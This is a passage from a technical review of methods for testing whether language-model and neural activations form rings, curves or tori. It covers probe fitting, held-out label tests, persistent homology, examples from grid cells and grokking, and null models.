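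A ring usually fitted dates best, a logarithmic line fitted durations and frequencies, and separate clusters fitted seasons. The same calendar dates gave a ring or clusters depending on the question at the end of the prompt. In a further experiment, a sphere fitted cities better than a flat map did.

The table gives the seven distance functions, where $\delta=y_i-y_j$ and $M$ is the largest label. The stress values are for Llama 3.2 3B, converted from the logarithms that Tiblias and colleagues report.

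| Shape | Ideal distance | Stress, dates | Stress, seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\lvert\delta\rvert$ | 15.7% | 0.18% |
| Logarithmic line | $\lvert\log y_i-\log y_j\rvert$ | 29.4% | 0.20% |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lvert\delta\rvert)$ | 11.7% | 0.14% |
| Logarithmic semicircle | $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lvert\log y_i-\log y_j\rvert)$ | 14.1% | 0.16% |
| Ring | $2\sin(\pi\min(\lvert\delta\rvert,1-\lvert\delta\rvert))$ | 10.4% | 0.15% |
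| Discrete ring | $\min(\lvert\delta\rvert,M+1-\lvert\delta\rvert)$ | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 63.0% | 0.11% |

Different shapes often get similar scores. Tiblias and colleagues first split the activations into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this five times. They applied a Friedman test, which ranks the shapes within each repeat and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance, and then a Nemenyi test, which compares the ranks pair by pair. For most tasks, the best shape was not clearly better than the second to fourth. They then resampled the same activations with replacement 500 times (bootstrapping), and the best shape stood out on every task except warm and cold months. But they used at most 500 activations per model and task, and resampling adds no new ones. The second result therefore shows that the ranking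 is stable for these activations, but it doesn't establish that one shape best describes the model's representations.

Some of the scores also depend on the shapes themselves, whatever the model does. In three dimensions, at most four points can be equally far apart, so the cluster hypothesis could never fit 365 dates. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that a model stores dates as unordered categories. The discrete ring can't fit the seasons exactly either, because it requires neighbouring seasons to be 1 apart and opposite ones 2 apart, but a square with sides of 1 has a diagonal of only 1.41. For four equally common seasons, the target points from step 1 already have a stress of 5.7%, about what the model scored.

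The other six shapes all fit the seasons with a stress of 0.2% or less, but they can't all describe how the model arranges the seasons.

### Seven weekdays in the wrong order

Almost any shape fits the seasons because a linear map has so many free parameters. If $n$ activations are linearly independent, then for any choice of $n$ targets, some linear map sends the activations to them. An activation in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, and the map is trained on at most 450 activations at a time, so it could fit any shape perfectly on its training data. Tiblias and colleagues therefore score the map on held-out activations, but this is not enough when those activations have the same labels as the training ones.

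Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven unrelated categories. The activations for day $k$ cluster around a centre at distance 1 along their own perpendicular direction $e_k$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ in every direction. Pick any seven points $t_k$ around a circle of radius 1 and use the map

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{7}t_k\,e_k^{\top} .$$

A new prompt about Wednesday maps to Wednesday's target plus some noise. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2\sum_k\|t_k\|^2=7\sigma^2=0.07$, so R² on new prompts is 0.93 even though the model has no ring. This calculation does not depend on the order of the targets, so the sequence Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday, Thursday, Wednesday, Saturday fits as well as calendar order.

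A scrambled order can fit well even when the days do lie on a ring. Suppose the days lie on a ring of radius 1 in calendar order, each day is also offset by 0.2 in its own direction, and the noise is 0.01. A map that uses only the offsets fits any order of the days with an R² of 0.98. The calendar order reaches 0.9998, but a researcher who tried only a scrambled order would have no reason to doubt that order.

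Holding out an entire day is a much better test. If the days are unrelated categories, a fit to six of them contains no information about where the seventh belongs. The smallest map that fits the six, with an offset, puts the seventh at the average of the other targets, which is slightly across the centre from its correct position. In the example with a real ring, the same procedure puts the missing day 98% of the way from the centre to its correct position.

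### Which published tests hold out label values

Engels and colleagues don't describe splitting the data by day for their circular probe, and each starting day occurs in seven of the 49 prompts. Tiblias and colleagues split by activation. With four seasons, every label in the test set also occurs in training. For dates, if 450 training activations are spread evenly over 365 days, about 71% of the held-out activations have a date that also occurs in training, and most of the others have a date close to one that does. Holding out whole months would be a more convincing test.

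Tiblias and colleagues also refitted the shapes with shuffled labels. For seasons in Llama 3.2 3B, the stress rose from 0.4% to 37%. The shuffle must have given different labels to activations from the same season, because renaming the four seasons would not change the ideal distances between clusters. The control therefore shows that the season can be read from the activations. A control for order would swap labels between whole groups, so that every Monday activation was labelled Friday. Even in the easier test, the correct labels fit only slightly better than the shuffled ones for a ring of clock times in Qwen 2.5, with a stress of 35% compared with 38%.

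*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) fits a probe made of sine waves to six weekdays and tests it on the held-out seventh, and does the same for other ordered sets. It reports high accuracy in every model it evaluates. The probe would be very unlikely to pass this test if the labels were in a scrambled order, although a week provides only seven test cases.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trains a circular probe to predict the last digit of the numbers from 0 to 999 from their token embeddings, then tests it on held-out numbers. Test accuracy was 84% for a model trained to add nine-digit numbers and 11% for one trained on three-digit numbers, where chance is 10%. The second result shows that the fit can fail. But all ten digits also appear in the probe's training data, so a high score mainly shows that the last digit is easy to read from the embeddings, and another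 order of digits around the circle might work too.

### Measuring distances without a fitted map

A method that fits no map cannot rearrange the days. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, compare distances between activations directly with distances between concepts. They treat a feature as a set of values $z$ with a distance $d$ between them, such as the number of days between two dates, and scale each representation $\phi(z)$ to length 1. Their hypothesis is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity is a smooth function $g(d^2)$ that falls as $d$ increases. Since $g(0)=1$,

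$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

Each short step along the curve of activations is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step between concepts. These steps add up, so the length of a whole path scales by the same factor, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

This suggests two checks. The first is to plot cosine similarity against $d^2$ and compute Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when one quantity is a function of the other, whatever the form of the function. For the second, Modell and colleagues link each representation to its $K$ nearest neighbours, using the smallest $K$ that keeps the graph connected. They then compute the Pearson correlation between $d$ and the length of the shortest path between two representations in the graph.

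They applied both checks to the 20th-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When they sorted the years by path length from 1900, the rank correlation with the true order was over 0.99. If the years formed a closed ring, 1999 would be one of the closest years to 1900 and the correlation would be much lower. The years therefore seem to form an open curve, although they look like a ring in two principal components.

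However, path length was not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced the year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, because GPT-2 came out in 2019. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.99, and the Chatterjee coefficient was 0.84. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. They chose the new scale after the first one failed, so it needs testing on other models. In OpenAI's text embeddings, calendar dates matched a ring with a Pearson correlation of 0.97, but the evidence for a ring of colours was weak.

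These checks also require judgment. The text embeddings matched simple distances only after a projection onto the first few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. One wrong link between distant parts of a curve can also create a shortcut that makes the path lengths wrong, and Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. Smooth data are another problem. A random walk would pass the path test, because equal stretches of time produce paths of about equal length, but in the first plot its cosine similarity would fall in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$.

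*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also compares distances along curves. It fits cubic splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces, to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and to its output probabilities. For weekdays and months, distances along the two curves were strongly correlated. A spline can bend as needed, so this method doesn't depend on a short list of shapes. But if the researcher supplies the order in which both curves pass through the days, and the steps are about equal, the distances will correlate whatever that order is. The nearest-neighbour links of Modell and colleagues use no labels and avoid this problem.

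### One probe for each value

Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each value, so they didn't have to choose a shape in advance. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then trained a logistic classifier to predict the character count from an activation, with 150 possible counts. The classifier treats the counts as unordered categories, so swapping the labels 10 and 90 in the training data would only swap their probes. Any smooth order among the probes therefore has to come from the activations.

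After the first layer, the probes had a typical error of 5 characters. Six principal components explained 82% of the variance in the probes' 150 weight vectors, compared with 95% for the average activations. The difference may come from estimation error in each probe.

The probes also showed an effect called ringing. Each probe responds most to its own count and less to nearby counts, but its response rises again for counts further away. The similarities between the average activations follow the same pattern, going from positive to negative and back to positive.

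Ringing results from packing many values into a few dimensions. Suppose we want each point on a circle to be similar only to its close neighbours. Such a narrow peak is a sum of slow and fast waves, and a space with few dimensions has room only for the slow ones. If the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves remain, with equal weight, the similarity at an angle $\theta$ is

$$s(\theta)=\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5} .$$

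The similarity between two points falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. This ringing occurs because the fast waves that would cancel the slow ones away from the peak are missing. A flat circle has only $\cos\theta$, which falls steadily to −1, so ringing is a sign that a curve uses more than two dimensions.

However, ringing does not indicate any particular mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern.

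### What labels buy and what they cost

With labels, a search is sensitive and takes little compute, since most of these fits are regressions on a few hundred activations. But labels don't help find a variable that nobody has thought of, and they can mislead when the researcher's variable differs slightly from the model's. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They found the right quantities by following SAE-like features through the computation.

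The result also depends on the prompts. Short templates produce tight clusters, which a scrambled order can fit most easily. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined 16-token excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter radius of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart. The excerpts did not systematically fill the regions between the days. This weakens the case for a continuous weekday feature, which rested partly on phrases such as "very late on Monday".

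A fit also gives no evidence about shapes that nobody tried. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) confirms that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle. But the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February, rather than by rotating around the circle. It uses the same number features as for ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Someone who fitted only circles with a period of 12 would get a good score and miss the features the model uses to add.

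## Persistent homology as a test for loops and holes

Persistent homology uses only the distances between points to find the loops and cavities in a point cloud and the range of distances over which each one exists. Unlike fitting a circle, it doesn't require a researcher to choose labels or a shape. Because it can work in the full activation space, it can distinguish a closed ring from an arch that only looks closed in two dimensions. However, it describes only a shape's holes, not its other properties.

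### From points to a barcode

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a distance $r$ and join every pair of points that are at most $r$ apart.
2. Wherever three points are all within $r$ of each other, fill in the triangle between them. Four such points make a solid tetrahedron, and so on. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex.
3. Count the holes in the complex.
4. Increase $r$ from zero, and record the distance at which each hole appears (its birth) and the distance at which triangles have filled it (its death).

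A barcode shows each hole as a bar running from its birth to its death. Long bars usually reflect the shape of the data, while short ones mostly come from accidental gaps between points.

The Betti numbers count the holes at a given $r$: $\beta_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of independent loops and $\beta_2$ the number of enclosed cavities.

| Shape | Pieces, $\beta_0$ | Loops, $\beta_1$ | Cavities, $\beta_2$ |
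|---|---|---|---|
| Seven separate clusters | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Line, arch or filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A torus has two loops, one around the tube and one around the hole in the middle, and one cavity, the inside of the tube. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses Betti numbers to classify networks that add numbers modulo $n$. These networks may represent a pair of inputs on a torus or on a disc.

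$\beta_1$ is the number of edges, minus the number of points, plus the number of pieces, minus the number of independent triangles. For example, if 12 points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are $2\sin 15^\circ=0.52$ apart. At $r=0.52$ there are 12 edges and no triangles, so $\beta_1=12-12+1-0=1$. At $r=1$, each point also connects to the points two steps away, which gives 24 edges and 12 triangles. $\beta_1=24-12+1-12$ is still 1, because the triangles only thicken the rim and leave the hole open.

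The loop dies when a triangle first contains the centre of the circle. With 12 points, the corners of that triangle are four steps apart and its sides are $2\sin 60^\circ=1.73$ long, so the loop lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, a death-to-birth ratio of 3.3. With seven points, such as idealized days of the week, it lasts from 0.87 to 1.95, a ratio of 2.2.

Persistent homology, applied in the full space, can distinguish some cases that look alike in a PCA plot. Twelve unrelated categories are all the same distance apart, so every edge and triangle appears at once and no loop ever forms. An idealized random walk in many dimensions has no loop either, although it looks like an arch in a PCA plot. Smooth similarity around a ring does produce a loop. For example, the ratio is about 4.8 for a random walk of 100 positions that returns to its start. A long bar can therefore rule out an arch, but it can't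 show whether a ring of months is a single circular feature or a by-product of which words occur together.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Moving every point by at most $\delta$ changes each birth and death by at most $2\delta$. This bound is weak for language model activations, which have so many coordinates that a little noise in each moves a point a long way.

Suppose the 12 points lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, the width of Mistral 7B, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.05$. The noise on each point is then a vector of length $0.05\times\sqrt{4096}=3.2$, over three times the radius of the ring. On average, it adds

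$$2\sigma^2D=2\times0.0025\times4096\approx20.5$$

to every squared distance. The loop is now born at about $\sqrt{0.27+20.5}=4.56$ and dies at about $\sqrt{3+20.5}=4.85$, so the ratio has dropped from 3.3 to 1.06.

The loop may still outlast any accidental one at this noise level, because its squared birth and death differ by 2.7, while the amount that noise adds varies between pairs with a standard deviation of only about 0.5. If the noise doubles to 0.1, that standard deviation grows to about 1.8 and the real loop becomes hard to pick out.

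Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, measured this decline on 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1. Their detection score is the gap between the longest and second-longest bars, divided by the longest. They set the score to zero if no hole has a death-to-birth ratio of at least 1.25, a rule that would also reject the 12 noisy points above. In 50 dimensions, the score reached zero at a noise level of about 0.2, and at a noise level of 0.25, the loop disappeared above about 30 dimensions.

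Damrich and colleagues also found that noise makes the loop hard to detect for different reasons in two dimensions and in 50. In two dimensions, it pushes some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills too early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty but all the distances become similar, so methods designed to cope with stray points don't help much. One they tested, distance-to-measure, failed at a lower noise level than ordinary distance did.

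### Projection and graph distances

One remedy is to average over prompts. With 100 prompts for each of the 12 items, the noise adds only 0.2 to the squared distances between the averages, and the ratio recovers to 2.6. But averaging reduces each item to a single point, so the variation within each item is lost.

Another option is to project the activations onto a few dimensions first. If a six-dimensional subspace contains the ring, and the researcher found that subspace using other data, the noise adds 0.03 and the ratio is 3.2. But projection can create a loop. PCA can send 12 unrelated categories to the corners of a regular 12-gon, which gives the same bar as a real ring, from 0.52 to 1.73 at radius 1. A loop that appears only after projection to a plane is therefore no better evidence than the PCA plot.

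Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary distances with distances along a graph. They link each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, since these links are still informative when long distances are not. They base the distance between two points on a random walk along the links, which takes every route into account, because stray links too easily distort shortest paths.

The effective resistance between points $i$ and $j$ is

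$$R_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{\sum_k d_k},$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the average number of steps a walker needs to get from $i$ to $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of links at point $k$. In large graphs this mostly reflects how many links the two points have, so Damrich and colleagues subtract a correction for that. The diffusion distance compares where two walkers are likely to be after $t$ steps, if one starts at $i$ and the other at $j$:

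$$D_{ij}(t)^2=\Big(\sum_k d_k\Big)\sum_k\frac{(P^t_{ik}-P^t_{jk})^2}{d_k},$$

where $P^t_{ik}$ is the probability that a walker from $i$ is at $k$ after $t$ steps.

Damrich and colleagues compared these with eleven other distances on five artificial shapes in up to 50 dimensions. The two random-walk distances did best on four of the shapes. On the torus, effective resistance did only as well as ordinary distance, and diffusion distance did poorly, although both improved with more points. To check for false positives, they looked for loops on a sphere, which has none, and no method found a persistent one. On six sets of gene-activity measurements known to contain one or two cycles, mostly cell division, effective resistance was the most reliable. Some of the other methods gave long bars for loops that did not match the known biology, so a long bar alone was not enough to identify a biological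 cycle.

These results are encouraging, but Damrich and colleagues reported each method at its best settings for each data set, and 50 dimensions is far fewer than 4,096. Nearest-neighbour graphs also work poorly for features with few values. If each day of the week forms a tight clump of 100 activations and $k$ is 15, all the links stay within the clumps. The graph then has seven disconnected pieces, so the homology calculation can't detect the ring.

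### From a loop to an angle

A barcode shows that a loop exists but not where each point lies on it. Circular coordinates, which de Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson introduced in 2011, assign each point an angle without using labels.

The calculation uses persistent cohomology, which gives the same barcode as persistent homology and also supplies a number $c_{ij}$ for each edge. These numbers can be chosen as integers that add up to zero around every filled triangle and to 1 around the loop. Least squares then spreads the total evenly, by finding the values $f_i$ that minimize

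$$\sum_{\text{edges}}\big(c_{ij}+f_j-f_i\big)^2 .$$

The angle of point $i$ is $360^\circ\times f_i$. For the 12 points at $r=0.52$, we can set $c=1$ on the edge from the last point back to the first and $c=0$ on the others. The solution gives every edge a share of 1/12, which correctly places the points 30 degrees apart.

The angle still has no meaning attached. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, introduced a method called CIRCOL that compares a loop with a list of candidate variables. For each candidate, it computes the change in angle $\omega_e$ along each edge $e$, taking the shorter way round and counting a full turn as 1. If $\alpha_e$ is the edge's share from the least-squares solution, the candidate's winding number and cost are

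$$\frac{\sum_e w_e\,\alpha_e\,\omega_e}{\sum_e w_e\,\alpha_e^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_e w_e\,\omega_e^2 ,$$

with weights $w_e$ that correct for uneven sampling. A variable that goes round once as the data go round once has a winding number of 1 or −1, and one unrelated to the loop has a winding number near 0. For a single loop, CIRCOL picks the cheapest candidate whose winding number is not zero. Doubling an angle doubles the winding number and quadruples the cost, so the method prefers the simplest description.

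Grande and Meilă tested CIRCOL on recordings of head-direction cells in a mouse, which each fire most when the animal faces a particular direction. They chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle and treated the order of the cells as unknown. CIRCOL found the correct order out of $7!/(7\times2)=360$ possibilities, counting rotations and reversals as the same order, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, it comes from one recording with a clear loop, and the researchers needed the true directions to choose suitable cells.

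The seven days of the week also have 360 possible circular orders. A linear fit often can't distinguish between them, but CIRCOL's cost would. If the activations form an evenly spaced ring and only neighbouring days are joined, the cost of the scrambled order used earlier (Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday, Thursday, Wednesday, Saturday) is 6.4 times that of the calendar order. If the days are unrelated categories, there is no loop, so the test doesn't apply.

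### The torus in grid cells

The most thorough use of persistent homology on a neural code comes from neuroscience. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is at any of many places on the floor, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, a module's joint activity should, in theory, lie on a torus.

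In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded six modules in three rats and analyzed 65 to 149 cells per module.

1. They smoothed each cell's firing rate over time and kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity.
2. They projected these onto six principal components.
3. They selected 1,200 points that best represented the dense parts of the cloud.
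4. They converted the distances into neighbour strengths, as UMAP does in its first stage, and computed the barcode with a program called Ripser.

While the rats explored an open arena, each of the six modules had four long bars, one for a connected piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. Each bar outlasted every corresponding bar in 1,000 shuffled versions of the recording.

A torus is a strong prediction because the arena floor is a flat square without holes, so the shape can't be a copy of the space. Gardner and colleagues then computed circular coordinates for both loops and found that most cells fired in a single patch of the torus. When the rats moved to a wheel-shaped track, the patches shifted by 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees if the cells were matched at random. For five of the six modules in the open arena, position on the torus carried more information about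 a cell's firing than the rat's real position did. To guard against overfitting, the researchers took the torus coordinates from the other environment and left out the cell they were predicting.

The torus also appeared during sleep, in five modules during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either stage, perhaps because its 72 cells were too few. Another showed none in slow-wave sleep until Gardner and colleagues restricted the analysis to 69 cells that fire in bursts. This result is weaker evidence than the others because they chose the subset after the first analysis failed.

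A barcode does not always identify a shape uniquely. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, it does so only when the data are two-dimensional everywhere, have no edges or singular points, and are orientable, meaning the surface has two distinct sides. A Klein bottle, which is not orientable, has the same Betti numbers as a torus when they are calculated modulo 2, the default in many programs. Gardner and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 47, which distinguishes the two.

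Later work supports the finding of a torus but complicates its explanation. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in recordings made with two techniques from head-fixed mice running on a wheel. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythms in the cells' firing are key to producing the torus. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect.

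### Loops that form during grokking

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorize their training examples first and learn to solve new ones much later, a delay known as grokking. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a loop forms when the network learns to solve new examples. They trained two-layer transformers and simpler feed-forward networks to add numbers modulo 113, 149 or 197, with five random starts for each setting. At regular checkpoints, they computed the barcode of the 128-dimensional vectors that each network used to represent the numbers.

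In the transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the longest loop bar was about 0.08 long during memorization and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks began to generalize. In the feed-forward networks, it reached 0.29 to 0.35. The analysis took about two minutes per network on an ordinary processor.

Tang and colleagues also scrambled a share of the training labels. With up to 10% scrambled, the transformers still generalized and the loop still formed. With 20% or more, they only memorized, and the link between loop length and test accuracy disappeared. Long training alone therefore does not produce the loop. On images of handwritten digits, a task with no cyclic structure, the longest bar grew slowly and no single loop dominated.

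In the transformers, the barcode changed about 1,000 training steps after accuracy did, a lag of only two checkpoints. The feed-forward networks showed no lag. This is too little evidence to conclude that networks generally learn a working solution first and refine its geometry afterwards.

The bars are also surprisingly short. If 197 points were evenly spaced on one circle of radius 1, the bar would be 1.70 long. Tang and colleagues centred and normalized their data, so the scale may differ, but the networks probably don't use a single circle. Fourier analysis showed that the vectors concentrated on several frequencies, each with its own circle. 197 points spread over several circles at once are far apart, so any loop is born late. Circular coordinates could show whether the longest bar corresponds to one of these frequencies.

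### Barcodes of language-model activations

Several recent studies apply persistent homology to language models, but they use barcodes as summary statistics and do not test the shape of a particular feature.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts, recorded the activation at the last token in five layers, and reduced each barcode to 41 numbers, such as the number of bars and their average length. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the barcodes changed more early in training than expected if the checkpoints were in random order. Meanwhile, the three models that had not already been trained to follow instructions kept refusing only 2–3% of harmful prompts.

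The result suggests that activations can reorganize before behaviour visibly changes. It does not identify which features changed, because a loop through 750 assorted prompts has no obvious meaning. Simpler statistics, such as the average distance between points, also detected the initial burst of change, although they settled sooner than the loops did. Malhotra and colleagues compared their barcodes with those of random Gaussian clouds and found that the useful information was in how the 41 numbers changed together, not in any single one.

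Other studies build their clouds differently. *TIPS* (2026) treats all the tokens of one question as a cloud and reduces its dimensions before computing loops and pieces. A question with $T$ distinct tokens always has $T-1$ finite bars for pieces, so only their lengths carry information. Zigzag persistence follows holes from layer to layer. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) describes the method as linking the final-token activations of many prompts to their four nearest neighbours in each layer, and connecting adjacent layers through the structure they share.

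Testing one feature would require choosing inputs that vary mainly in that feature and predicting the Betti numbers before calculating them. For example, the calculation should find one long-lived loop if GPT-2 small represents the years of the 20th century as a ring, and none if it represents them as an open curve. If a loop appears, its circular coordinates should follow the order of the years.

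### What the method costs and misses

The number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of points. The 1,200 points that Gardner and colleagues kept have 719,400 pairs, 287 million triangles and 86 billion tetrahedra, which the calculation needs to find cavities. Damrich and colleagues give the worst-case running time as $n^6$ for loops and $n^9$ for cavities, so doubling the number of points could take 64 times as long for loops and 512 times as long for cavities. Ripser avoids storing most of the triangles, but better software can help only to a limited extent. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Ripser in the programming language Rust, and this version ran 13% faster on average than the standard package.

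Researchers therefore take subsamples, and the choice of points affects the result. Keeping only dense regions removes stray points that would fill a hole, but it can also open holes in a cloud that has none. One compromise is to compute graph distances from all the points and then take the subsample, so the discarded points still affect the distances between the remaining ones.

Many multidimensional features have no holes. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is open, and so are the curves for age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. A ring can also lose its hole if the feature's intensity varies. On a densely sampled ring, the loop dies at 1.73 times the radius of the innermost circle of points. If the weekday feature is sometimes faint, its points fill a cone towards the tip, and the loop's bar shrinks to nothing. Scaling every point to the same distance from the centre restores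 the hole, but in a plane it also turns any round cloud of points into a perfect ring.

Features that occur together complicate the test further. If a day and a month vary independently and each has its own ring, the activations form a torus. Its barcode has two loops and a cavity, but the days and months are still separate features by Engels and colleagues' definition, so a torus barcode does not show that a feature is irreducible. Each independent circle also multiplies the number of points needed. Twelve points are enough for one circle, but covering two equally well takes 144, and covering five takes 248,832. An ordinary sentence activates many features at once, which is a strong reason to isolate a candidate feature's subspace before computing the barcode.

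*Spokes, not a Ring* shows how to remove some of this interference. For each excerpt ending in a weekday, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim replaced that day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removed whatever the preceding text contributed equally to every day. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and seven distinct clumps appeared. The subtraction should make the loop much easier to detect, but the researcher has to know which words to swap.

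Persistent homology would detect a loop in those seven clumps, whether or not anything lies between them. The loop's birth gives some indication of whether the gaps are filled. On a continuous ring it falls towards zero as the sample grows, but with seven tight clumps it stays close to the width of the gaps. In the same study, adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so times of day left most of each gap empty. However, persistent homology ignores density. With thousands of excerpts per day, a few outliers could bridge every gap and lower the birth, so a researcher should also count the points in the gaps.

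## Null models and statistical controls

A long bar in a barcode or a high separability index means little until we know how often data without the claimed structure would score as well. A null model supplies such data. Researchers shuffle or regenerate the activations so that they keep some properties and lose others, then repeat the analysis. This tests whether the kept properties are enough to explain the result, so the choice of null model determines which alternative explanation is tested.

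The comparison usually ends in a p-value, the chance of scoring at least as high as the real data if the null model were true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a standard formula for $S$ artificial data sets:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{S+1}.$$

The added 1s keep the rate of false alarms at or below its stated level. They also keep $p$ from falling below $1/(S+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. The long bars that Gardner and colleagues found in grid cells were longer than those from all 1,000 of their shuffles, so their p-values are about 0.001.

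### Different shuffles test different explanations

Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared four null models on the same data in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*. They recorded the brain waves of 121 people listening to a 15-minute story, reconstructed the speech's changing loudness from the recordings, and correlated the reconstruction with the true loudness in five-second windows.

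Shuffling the loudness values in time made the signal jagged. A jagged signal rarely correlates with a smooth reconstruction, so the null correlations clustered tightly around zero and even weak real correlations would have looked significant. Circularly shifting the signal kept it intact, but short shifts left it almost aligned, so the null correlations averaged above zero. Phase randomization, which splits a signal into waves and gives each a random starting point, kept the smoothness but lost the sharp onsets of natural speech. Geirnaert and colleagues preferred to pair each reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story. They argue that none of these methods gives the one true null distribution, because each encodes a different hypothesis.

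The table lists the main null models for activations.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | All activations | Their link to the labels | An arrangement unrelated to the labels |
| Independently shuffled coordinates | The values of each coordinate | Dependence between coordinates | Effects of single coordinates |
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | Means, variances and correlations | Clumps, holes and curves | A plain elliptical cloud |
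| Phase-randomized sequence | The strength of each wave | How the waves line up | Smoothness alone |
| Circularly shifted sequence | The whole sequence | Its alignment with another sequence | Two unrelated smooth signals |
| Rewired neighbour graph | Each point's number of links | Which points are neighbours | Effects of link counts |
| Random subspace or latent group of equal size | The network, text and analysis | The choice of directions | What the analysis finds in any such group |
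| Untrained network | The architecture and text | The learned weights | Structure that needs no training |

The choice of coordinates to shuffle can change what the test controls for. Principal components are uncorrelated, so shuffling each component's values among the inputs preserves the covariance. Shuffling each raw coordinate's values destroys the covariance and gives a rounder cloud with more dimensions. A loop that is significant only against the raw-coordinate shuffle may just reflect that the real data vary in few directions.

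*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two null models. It shuffles labels when testing how accurately a classifier separates eight conditions. It permutes the coordinates differently for each condition when testing whether a distinction learned on some conditions carries over to others. This permutation preserves the shape of each condition's cloud of points but scrambles how the clouds lie relative to each other.

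The second method, applied to weekdays, would use a different permutation for each day and give seven unrelated clusters. If a ring fits the real activations better than it fits these clusters, some days are more alike than others. However, activations in one layer often share a large average vector. The permutations would send this vector in a different direction for each day, which would push the clusters much too far apart. Subtracting the average first avoids this.

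Gaussian data can help calibrate the separability index, which the histogram method inflates in small samples. A Gaussian sample with the same number of points as the real cluster would show how much of the cluster's score is inflation. This comparison is a weak test for a ring, though, because any set of tight clumps also looks very different from a Gaussian cloud.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a stricter version for neuroscience in *Structure in neural population recordings*. Recordings from many neurons are correlated across neurons, time and experimental conditions. Their artificial data match all three kinds of correlation but are otherwise as random as possible. If a pattern in the whole population also appears in these data, it is an expected by-product of simpler properties. Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to two published findings, one from the prefrontal cortex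 and one from the motor cortex. For the months, a comparable null model would preserve the similarity between each pair of months.

### What calendar order can prove

Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven unrelated categories, and a plot happens to show them around a ring. Seven days have 360 circular orders, so the chance of calendar order is 1 in 360, or 0.28%. Twelve months have $12!/(12\times2)$ orders, so the chance is 1 in 19,958,400. If we also accept a ring of days with one pair of neighbours swapped, eight orders count as a success and the chance rises to 2.2%.

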